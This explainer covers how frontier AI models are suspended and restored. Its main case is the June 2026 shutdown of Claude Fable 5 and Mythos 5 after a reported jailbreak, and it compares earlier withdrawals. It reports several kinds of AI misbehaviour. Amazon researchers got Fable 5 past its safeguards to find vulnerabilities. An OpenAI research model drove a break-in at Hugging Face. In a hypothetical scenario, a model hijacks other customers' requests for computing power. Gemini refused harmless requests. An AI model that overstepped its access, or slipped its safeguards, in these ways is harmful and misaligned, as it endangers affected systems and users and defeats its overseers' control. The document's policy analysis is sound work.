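# Suspending and restoring a frontier AI model after a security incident

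## What does it mean to suspend a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most users don't have their own copy of the model. They reach it through computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, so whoever runs the computers can cut off access. Suspending a model means cutting off access after it has been released, either with a plan to bring it back or with that question left open. Restoring it means giving access back, to everyone at once or to one group after another. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, suspended its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all users after a US government order, and restored them by 1 July.

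### From the weights to the user

A trained model consists of very large files of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Running a frontier model takes many specialised chips in a data centre. The developer loads the weights onto servers there and provides an application programming interface (API), an address to which other people's programs send requests. Each request includes a key that identifies the paying account. The developer's own apps use the same models, as do products that other companies build through the API. Users of those products may not know which model they are using.

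The developer can cut off access at any stage of that path. It can cancel one customer's key, close an app while leaving the API open, reject requests for one model while still serving its other models, or take the servers offline.

When cloud providers also sell access to a model, suspending it everywhere can require more than one company to act. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, under different arrangements. On Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models from many developers, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that only Amazon's team can enter, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The developer cannot log in and stop that copy, so presumably someone at Amazon has to. Amazon's customers can also buy a version that Anthropic operates itself, which Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* compares with the Bedrock version. On Microsoft's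 cloud, Anthropic runs the service whether the hardware is Microsoft's or Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Google's cloud has both an Anthropic-managed and a Google-managed version.

None of these switches works on weights that the developer has published. Meta, OpenAI and several Chinese companies have released models for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can roll back all the existing copies, and that a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do (monitor use, limit rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, discontinue the model) and notes that the developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. Anyone who has a copy can remove the safety training and share the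 altered version, a risk that the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls tamperability.

Because most large-scale AI runs on rented chips, cloud companies could partly suspend an open model by finding and shutting down copies on their own machines. They could not reach stolen copies or copies on private hardware.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and fallback models

A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from using a model for harm. Developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, and they add account checks, monitoring and classifiers around it. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Two products can use the same weights with different safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable to the public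 with strong safeguards and provided Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Strictly speaking, then, a developer suspends a product, which consists of weights, safeguards and a list of who may use them.

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and let harmful ones through. Anthropic deliberately sets its own to block some requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, and calls this a safety margin. Blocking a harmless request is a false positive, and it can hinder legitimate work. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026, it first tried commercial models, which refused to read the attacker's commands. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that the team finished its analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events using GLM 5.2. Because the team ran this model on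 its own machines, no supplier could filter its requests or switch the model off.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far they reach. A minor one gets into the safety margin and no further, or at most into ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. (The company has a stake in this grading, since it files the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 under "minor".)

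A fallback model is a less capable model that answers when the original model is withdrawn or blocks a request. The Claude apps switch to it automatically and notify the user, but programmers using the API have to set up the switch.

### The measures, from mild to severe

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was the first systematic account of what a developer can do to a model after release. It applies cybersecurity incident response, with its stages of preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, to AI models behind an API. It groups the developer's options into five types: limits on users, limits on frequency of access, limits on capabilities and features, limits on kinds of use, and shutdown. O'Brien, Ee and Williams left out open models, for which they thought such restrictions "largely unenforceable".

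The paper is now dated. It came out in 2023, the same year as GPT-4, and its example incidents are invented. But its list of measures has held up well, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats it almost unchanged. The table takes most of its measures from that list but orders them roughly by how restrictive they are.

| Measure | What the developer does | Who loses what |
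| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban accounts | Shuts out particular users, groups or countries | Those users lose the model; others notice nothing |
| Limit rates | Caps prompts per hour, calls to outside programs, or the number of users | Everyone gets less, and heavy automated use suffers most |
| Remove a feature or tool | Turns off web browsing, say, or customers' ability to retrain the model | Products that depend on the feature break |
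| Block a kind of request | Adds or tightens a classifier, or forbids a use | Some harmless requests fail along with the harmful ones |
| Restrict access to vetted users | Keeps an approved list and shuts out the rest | The general public loses the model |
| Return to an earlier version | Puts the older model back in place of the new one | Everyone loses the newer abilities but keeps a service |
| Switch off | Withdraws the model everywhere, or cuts the power to its servers | Everyone loses the model, perhaps for a while |
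| Delete | Destroys the weights and the systems around them | Everyone loses the model for good |

The order is only rough. A rate limit strict enough to make a product useless is worse for customers than a return to last month's version, and developers can combine measures, for instance by removing a feature for everyone except outside auditors.

Developers have used several of these. OpenAI blocked users in Italy in 2023. Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people in February 2024, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites as an example of a company restricting a model after a comparatively minor incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reprints survey answers in which OpenAI wrote that it can roll back a model worldwide and had done so after an update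 made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said a global rollback would take it less than 12 hours. Deletion still appears only in policy documents. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions it "as a last resort", and the paper criticizes the framework for not specifying what would trigger a withdrawal.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted the milder tools because shutting down a model can break the applications that other companies have built on it, which in some industries could lead to deaths. The shutdowns they cited were easier because few people had come to depend on the models. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model as more products depended on it. Anthropic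 also suspended Fable 5 after three days, but the company says the model had already been released to hundreds of millions of people.

Later work has added less than one might expect. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, using one media article for each entry. Classifying the responses required adding four categories to an existing MIT list of risk mitigations, including one for corrective and restrictive actions. The data cover what the press reported, which may differ from what companies did, and don't measure whether the responses worked. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still calls for tested playbooks on when to revoke API access or roll back a version.

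*Beyond Training* (2026) defines an off-switch for AI platforms as a set of documented procedures: limiting rates, suspending a particular customer, retiring a model version on a schedule with notice, and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. It also includes rollback, but has no separate entry for switching off one model for everyone at once while the rest of the service keeps running, which is what Anthropic did in June 2026.

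### Outages, retirements, unreleased models and recalls

A suspended model can look the same to a user as one that is down because of a fault or too much traffic, but somebody has to decide to suspend a model and to end the suspension. An outage ends when engineers repair the fault or the traffic falls. The API makes a similar distinction for single requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that an overloaded server returns an error, whereas a blocked request returns a technically successful response marked as a refusal. Only the refusal sends the request on to a fallback model, so customers can't rely on that handover during an outage.

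Retiring a model is also deliberate, but it is scheduled and meant to be permanent. Anthropic first marks an older model as deprecated and recommends a replacement, so customers can keep using the old model while they switch. It retires the model later.

Customers lose nothing when a developer decides not to release a model. The distinction between withholding a model and suspending one is not entirely sharp, however, because release is a matter of degree. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from systems reserved for a company's own staff, through hosted access, to weights that anyone can download. A developer can also suspend a model that only its employees use. This stops work inside the company and raises many of the same questions about who decides and on what evidence, but there are no customers to inform.

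"Recall" is the least fitting term for suspending a hosted model, though Anthropic used it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), when it objected to "recalling a commercial model" over one narrow jailbreak. In an ordinary recall, the goods are already in people's homes, and the maker has to find the owners and persuade them to act. A hosted model never leaves the servers, so the developer can cut off access and restore it without users' cooperation. Open weights would need a true recall, but nobody can make the holders comply. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, if a model counts as a consumer product, developers could still look to the US rules on recall notices for the form and content of notices to customers.

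### What sets a suspension off

Sometimes people use a model to do harm. In the 2023 paper's first hypothetical incident, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. Users then build autonomous agents on the model, some of which run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government while others hunt for trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the lower cap for everyone except customers such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later, after identifying the culprits. Developers mostly respond to real misuse more mildly. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on malicious users they have caught and accounts they have banned. Because these users have accounts, a narrow measure such as a ban has a fair chance of working, though a banned user may open another account.

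In other cases, someone finds a weakness but nobody knows of any harm. Anthropic described the Fable 5 case this way, writing on the day of the suspension that it had received no disclosure of a concerning jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". In the paper's second scenario, a leaked rival model helps users write prompts that defeat a company's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company's model reveals, among other things, a process for making rabies airborne, though no attack follows in the story. The company considers keeping its trusted customers connected but decides against it because the attackers might break into their accounts. It withdraws the model completely until it has retrained its detection systems and tested the repair.

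Suspending a model over a weakness that nobody has exploited rests on a forecast, so it is the easiest kind of suspension to dispute. The terms are also unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates reportable incidents from "precursor events", such as near-misses and worrying signals, and prefers voluntary channels for precursors. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which would have to file the mandatory reports. An unexploited jailbreak could well count as a precursor, but a weakness becomes misuse as soon as somebody exploits it. The brief does not address when a developer should suspend a model.

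Finally, the model itself may do something harmful that no user asked for. In the paper's last scenario, a user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and the model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off everyone but a short list of essential users. About 15% of those users' requests still get unrelated answers, because the fault lies in the model and vetting users doesn't fix it. While the chief executive is asleep, the head of the security team shuts the model down. The company then refuses to restore an older version, the usual fallback, until it knows whether that version would behave the same way.

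The Hugging Face break-in is a real case of this type. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, OpenAI investigated and named an internal research model as the main driver, and it linked the intrusion to its own cybersecurity tests, which it had run with reduced safeguards. OpenAI could halt its own use of the model, but it had no customer to ban, and switching off ChatGPT would not have stopped the intrusion.

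## What happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without an export licence. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. More than 100 American organisations received permission to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The government withdrew its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. These dates are undisputed, but the government and the company disagree about what they told each other on 12 June. It is still unclear whether Anthropic could have kept part of the service running.

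### The release

Anthropic had been widening access to its Mythos models since April. It gave an earlier version to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme, but kept it from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) counts 12 launch partners, then some 40 more American software companies, then an administration-approved list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. It also cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions, a telecommunications company, caused friction before Fable 5 came out.

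In June a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, and the public received the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Accounts differ on how far the US government had agreed to the launch. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that it had explicit approval. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies inside the Commerce Department had days earlier tested and approved Fable 5, in an article that ran as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. A source close to the company made a weaker claim in Axios' *How Amazon and the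 White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object. The weaker claim is safer to rely on, because it's not clear what a formal approval would have consisted of. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing but, as the first-day report in The Irish Times noted, stopped short of letting the government block a release.

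### Friday 12 June

The incident began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it.

The table shows what followed on the Friday, in Eastern time. Most entries come from anonymous sources in Axios' first report, Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a reconstruction from 3 July. Two times are more reliable because Anthropic stated when the letter arrived, and Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until the model stopped responding.

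| Time | Event | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others meet about the model | Officials, to Politico |
| About noon | Officials first ask for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A person close to Anthropic, to Politico |
| 1pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
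| By about 1:15pm | Amodei is on the phone with senior officials | A person close to Anthropic, to Politico |
| Afternoon | Amodei takes part in three calls with officials | Officials, to Politico |
| 5:21pm | The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives | Anthropic, on the record |
| Night | Amodei phones Lutnick, who confirms that he wants the models offline | One US official, to Axios |
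| 9:59pm | Fable 5 stops answering | Willison, from his own log |

The letter arrived almost three hours after the reported 90-minute deadline expired at 2:30pm, so officials did not treat that deadline as a hard limit. Fable 5 kept answering for four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, although the order took effect immediately. Amodei's call to Lutnick may account for some of that delay, but the official did not say when it took place. Willison's log covers only his own account, but Axios and Fortune both also put the general cut-off at about 10pm.

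### The way back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. Herrera and Nolan wrote that those talks ended at an impasse on Tuesday. If so, the impasse was short, because by Thursday 18 June Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal, and an Anthropic executive in Seoul had told reporters that the models would be back "in the coming days". Mythos 5 returned after eight more days and Fable 5 after thirteen.

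On the afternoon of Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had played a large part in the technical talks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the letter, which allowed more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* added that the listed organisations and Anthropic could let their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

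Officials lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Lutnick confirmed the decision on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day through Anthropic's apps and API. Anthropic promised only to restore it "as quickly as possible" on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

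Anthropic gave a date but no hour for Fable 5's release, so the model was live for between just under three days and just under four before it was suspended. Anthropic gave no hour for its return either. If Fable 5 returned at midnight at the start of 1 July, the earliest possible time, it was offline for 18 days and two hours. Bove's article, time-stamped 12:20pm that day, describes the return as complete, so the gap was at most 18 days and 14 hours. Fable 5 was therefore offline for roughly five times as long as it had been available. Axios' "20-day showdown" counts both the first and last calendar days, while Fortune's "two-week" standoff is too short.

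The length of the Mythos 5 suspension varied by customer. The listed American organisations waited at least thirteen and a half days, and perhaps a few more, because Anthropic still had to reconnect them after the letter came. Its other Glasswing partners waited longer, and on 30 June the company was still negotiating with the government over their access. In a one-line update on 1 July, Anthropic announced that access to both models was restored, but did not specify for whom. Two days later, Axios still called it uncertain when allied countries would get Anthropic's models, presumably meaning Mythos 5, since Fable 5 was already back worldwide.

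### Did Amodei refuse?

David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI czar who still advises Trump, gave the government's version under his own name on 13 June. He wrote on X, according to Fortune's (2026) summary, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks may have heard this second-hand, since Politico does not name him among the officials who joined the calls.

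The officials who spoke to Politico gave a similar but more detailed account. They said they urged Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and work with the government on the vulnerability. Amodei defended the safeguards, argued that a narrow bypass was less dangerous than a universal one, asked for more time and information, and made no commitments. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". One senior White House official called the export controls a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us". The officials also blamed part of the day's delay on Amodei being at a wellness retreat, a claim an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false".

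Anthropic's statement that night did not mention the calls. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, that the letter contained no specifics, and that it believed the situation was a misunderstanding. After Politico's article appeared, a person close to Anthropic denied that officials had offered the company a choice. The person said there was no begging or asking, "just a declared 90 minute deadline", with no details of the threat.

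These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that officials wanted the models down that afternoon and that Amodei did not take them down. Officials may have seen a demand with a deadline as a request, while Anthropic took it as an ultimatum. There was also time between 1pm and 5:21pm for officials to make both a request and an ultimatum. An official told Axios there were hours of talks "early Friday", which is harder to reconcile with officials first asking for Amodei at noon, unless they had been talking to other people at the company. The person close to Anthropic said it offered other senior leaders while he was unavailable.

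The claim that Amodei refused to *fix* the bypass is weaker. A source close to the company denied it to Axios, and nobody could have delivered a fix that afternoon. Security experts told the Financial Times that this kind of repair takes weeks, and Anthropic's eventually took about two and a half. Withdrawal was therefore the only way to meet a demand to "fix it or withdraw it" that Friday. Officials may have wanted a promise to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened had Anthropic "moved to fix or pause access" and not dismissed the finding as isolated. Anthropic's statement called the vulnerabilities minor, so it is easy to believe that officials thought the company was dismissing the finding.

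Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence may well be accurate about what the government provided, but the company probably knew what the bypass was. Amazon had already shared its findings with Anthropic, according to both Fortune and the Financial Times, and Anthropic wrote in the same statement that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. Still, it couldn't be sure that officials had no other evidence. A White House official told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof", but nobody has published what the NSA concluded.

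Axios' July reconstruction, the fullest of the later accounts, doesn't settle the matter. It adds one US official's account that Lutnick phoned Amodei at Trump's direction, told him the problem needed a quick solution, and warned him that a letter was coming. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had asked Lutnick when the government first raised its concerns, whether it had asked for a voluntary pause before issuing the order, and whether it had shown the company its evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They wanted answers by 26 June. Dated answers would resolve most of the disagreement.

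### What danger did the government have in mind?

Officials talked to the press about a jailbreak, but Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter. According to Reuters, which saw a copy, he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in Dawn, 2026).

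The two reasons are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could also use a jailbreak. The legal basis may partly explain the wording. The House members understood Lutnick to have used a rule about military-intelligence uses, which would have required him to cite that kind of risk whatever had prompted him to act.

There may have been a third reason. On 13 June, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti had one unnamed source for this and could not say which group it was or how it had gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that officials had not raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

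The White House later told Axios that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post described the entity as a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had added to its partner list. Other outlets suggested it was SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic confirmed that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and said Anthropic had done so quickly, without being threatened.

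So there was a real dispute about a partner to which Anthropic itself had given access. Because it took place some weeks before the shutdown, it must have involved the earlier Mythos model and not Mythos 5. The public reports don't establish that the partner had the ties officials suspected, or that anyone in China used the model.

The partner dispute helps explain why the order took Mythos 5 away from vetted partners. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, but that is a poor reason to withdraw Mythos 5 from partners who already had it with fewer safeguards. Concern about who those partners were is a better reason. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's report triggered a measure that part of the government already wanted, and Amodei may have had less chance of talking officials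 out of it than he thought.

Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Sacks and White House officials denied any connection, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that "every passing day" proved his department right to have thrown the company out.

### Could Anthropic have kept some customers online?

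On paper, Anthropic could still serve Americans at home. In the sentence that Bloomberg quoted and News Times (2026) reposted, Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic provided the models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general public shutdown, and Albergotti wrote that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. Anthropic says it did so because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

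The explanation holds up for Fable 5, which was open to hundreds of millions of people, on that Friday night. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have been quick, but foreign nationals living in the United States would still have had access, and US export rules treat giving them the technology as an export too. Anthropic could have asked users to declare that they were American, but few lawyers would have recommended relying on that while Lutnick was threatening "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Business customers would have had to sort their own staff by nationality, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the controls needed for that as something companies must now start to consider. Anthropic would also have had to shut out its own foreign employees, presumably including some of the people who keep the service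 running.

Mythos 5 is a harder case for the company. It had few users, all organisations that Anthropic had vetted. Anthropic could have asked each one to certify that only Americans would use the model, though it could hardly have done so in a single evening. Lutnick's letter of 26 June instead approved organisations and exempted their foreign staff from the licence requirement. Anthropic could not have granted that exemption itself.

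A lack of time explains the two weeks after the shutdown even less well. Banks and other businesses routinely check identity documents online, so Anthropic could probably have built a service for verified Americans before 1 July. It could also have applied for a licence, which the letter expressly allowed. The Reuters, Axios and Fortune accounts of the talks describe negotiations over safeguards but don't mention Anthropic trying either option.

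Amodei's call to Lutnick on the Friday night suggests why. An unnamed US official told Axios that Amodei had realised the order would in effect force the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Only one official is the source for this, but it fits what both sides say about that afternoon, when officials were demanding that the models be taken down and had not yet limited the demand to foreigners' access. Keeping Fable 5 available only to Americans would have met the wording of the order but defeated its purpose, and Lutnick could have responded with a second letter.

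Some US government agencies may have kept access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 after Anthropic announced that it was removing both models for all users. On 15 June the Financial Times, citing US officials and company executives, reported that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's "most advanced models". The newspaper didn't specify which models, and the agencies may have been using the earlier Mythos model instead.

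## How have other withdrawn AI systems come back?

Between November 2022 and January 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google and xAI each withdrew an AI product, or part of one, that the public was already using. Most users later got back the product or a replacement. The quickest return took about a day, because OpenAI had an older version of the model ready, and the slowest took six months while Google prepared a replacement. Meta's Galactica demo never returned. Most of these cases concerned privacy, offensive content or a model's manner, so they are an imperfect guide to restoring a model withdrawn over a security weakness.

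| System | Trigger | Who decided | Time away | What came back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galactica, Meta's model for scientific text (November 2022) | Fluent but false science | Meta | Permanent for the public demo | Nothing, though researchers could still get the weights |
| ChatGPT worldwide (20 March 2023) | Leak of chat titles and payment details | OpenAI | A few days at most | The same service with the bug patched |
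| ChatGPT in Italy (March to April 2023) | The same leak, plus concerns about training data and children | Italy's data protection authority restricted data processing; OpenAI closed access | About four weeks | The service with new notices, opt-out forms and an age question, after the authority set nine demands |
| Images of people in Google's Gemini app (February to August 2024) | Inaccurate and offensive pictures | Google | Six months for the first paying users, about a year for free ones | A newer image model, on conditions Google set itself |
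| Update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT (April 2025) | Excessive flattery | OpenAI | About a day to reverse the update | The previous version |
| Gemma, an open Google model, in AI Studio (31 October 2025) | Invented accusations against a senator | Google | No return date announced | Nothing in AI Studio, though developers kept API access |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot (January 2026) | Sexualised edits of photos of real people | xAI limited the feature; Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok | 22 days in Indonesia, 12 in Malaysia | Grok with limits on editing photos of real people |
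| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | A reported jailbreak | The US Commerce Department restricted access; Anthropic switched the model off | About 18 days | The model with a new classifier, after the government withdrew its controls |
| OpenAI's internal research model (July 2026) | The Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | No public service to interrupt | Nothing for customers, who never had the model |

### ChatGPT: a leak, then a regulator

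On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the leak to a bug in redis-py, open-source software that its servers used to fetch stored user data. The servers shared a pool of connections to the data store. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next user's request could receive it. This usually caused only an error, but if the leftover data matched the type the server expected, the user saw someone else's information. At 1am Pacific time that day, OpenAI had made a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

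OpenAI patched the bug, tested the patch, and added a check that data belonged to the user requesting it. It also searched its logs to identify the affected users. OpenAI found that, besides chat titles, the leak may have exposed names, addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window, and it notified them. ChatGPT was back within the week. Users' chat histories returned a little later, with a few hours missing.

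Press reports of the leak prompted Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an inquiry, which soon covered much more than the bug. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no evident legal basis for training on it. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it. On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order temporarily limiting OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy.

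The Garante had not explicitly ordered a shutdown, but ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type. The Associated Press (2023) reported that it was unclear how Italy would block the service nationally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT in Italy, according to The Decoder (2023). OpenAI's task was much easier than Anthropic's in June 2026 because it only had to block access from one country and didn't have to sort its users by nationality.

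The two sides moved quickly. OpenAI emailed on 3 April to offer a meeting, its managers spoke to the authority by video on 5 April, and it sent letters on the next two days asking for the order to be lifted. On 11 April the authority published its terms, in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the emergency order once OpenAI had met the first seven of nine demands, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI reported back on 28 April, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority's final decision, records OpenAI's answers to each demand:

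1. *Explain to the public, including people who don't use ChatGPT, how OpenAI trains on their data.* OpenAI published a privacy policy that covered training.
2. *Let people object to the use of their data.* OpenAI put up a form for European users and provided an email address.
3. *Let people correct false statements about themselves, or have their data erased if correction is technically impossible.* OpenAI said it was still researching correction. In the meantime people could use the same form or email address.
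4. *Show the notice to new users before they register and to existing users when they return.* OpenAI linked the policy from its home, login and registration pages, and showed existing users a window with the links.
5. *Stop citing a contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data.* OpenAI switched to "legitimate interest", one of the two bases the authority had offered. The other was consent.
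6. *Let users opt out of having their conversations used for training.* OpenAI provided a form.
7. *Ask users' ages and shut out minors.* OpenAI asked new users for a date of birth and turned away children under 13. Users aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed.
8. *Submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May and start it by 30 September.* OpenAI listed several possible methods in May. In September it chose Yoti, an outside company that checks identity documents or estimates age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years.
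9. *Run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed in advance.* OpenAI gave a newspaper interview, bought space in two newspapers and offered to make a video, all without agreeing the content first.

OpenAI had not fully met the first seven demands when ChatGPT returned. The authority had asked for an age check that excluded minors, but OpenAI let teenagers in if they said a parent had agreed. OpenAI fell further short on the demand to correct what ChatGPT said about people, although the authority had allowed erasure as an alternative. Correction was also the only demand that might have required changing the model itself. The others called for documents, forms, age checks and publicity, which OpenAI could produce in weeks.

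The authority accepted the answers anyway, though the investigation continued. In a statement reported in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), it described the new information and rights as improvements and noted that some extended to users outside Europe. According to The Fix, Italian users saw a message headed "Welcome back, Italy", with a button to confirm their age and a more prominent link to the privacy policy.

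The information campaign led to a lasting dispute. On 18 May the authority objected strongly that OpenAI had started it without the authority's agreement. OpenAI then offered to put messages on television and radio, but in June the authority found that the plans fell short of its expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for this and other violations, and ordered a six-month campaign.

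A court in Rome annulled that decision in March 2026. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Italian authority should have passed the case to Ireland once Ireland's data protection authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024. PPC Land noted that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with EU data protection law. OpenAI had changed the service within a month of the emergency order, but the legal objections behind the order were still unresolved three years later.

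### Gemini: a fix that took longer than promised

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024. Users soon got it to produce historically inaccurate images, including racially diverse Nazis, and on Thursday 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. A spokesman told Platformer that Google would release an improved version "soon" (*Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*). The following Monday, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to NBC Boston.

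Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the day after the pause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that someone asking for football players wouldn't get players of only one ethnicity. But it hadn't accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned.

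Google co-founder Sergey Brin attributed the failure mostly to a lack of thorough testing, according to Fortune (2024). In a note to staff reported by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai promised better launch procedures and "robust evals and red-teaming". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

Google did not start restoring images of people until late August, when *New in Gemini* announced early access for paying subscribers, starting in English. By then Google had replaced Imagen 2 with a newer image model, Imagen 3, and said it had improved its test sets, red-teaming and product principles. The feature would not make photorealistic images of identifiable people, or any images of minors. The announcement did not report how often the new model made the old mistakes.

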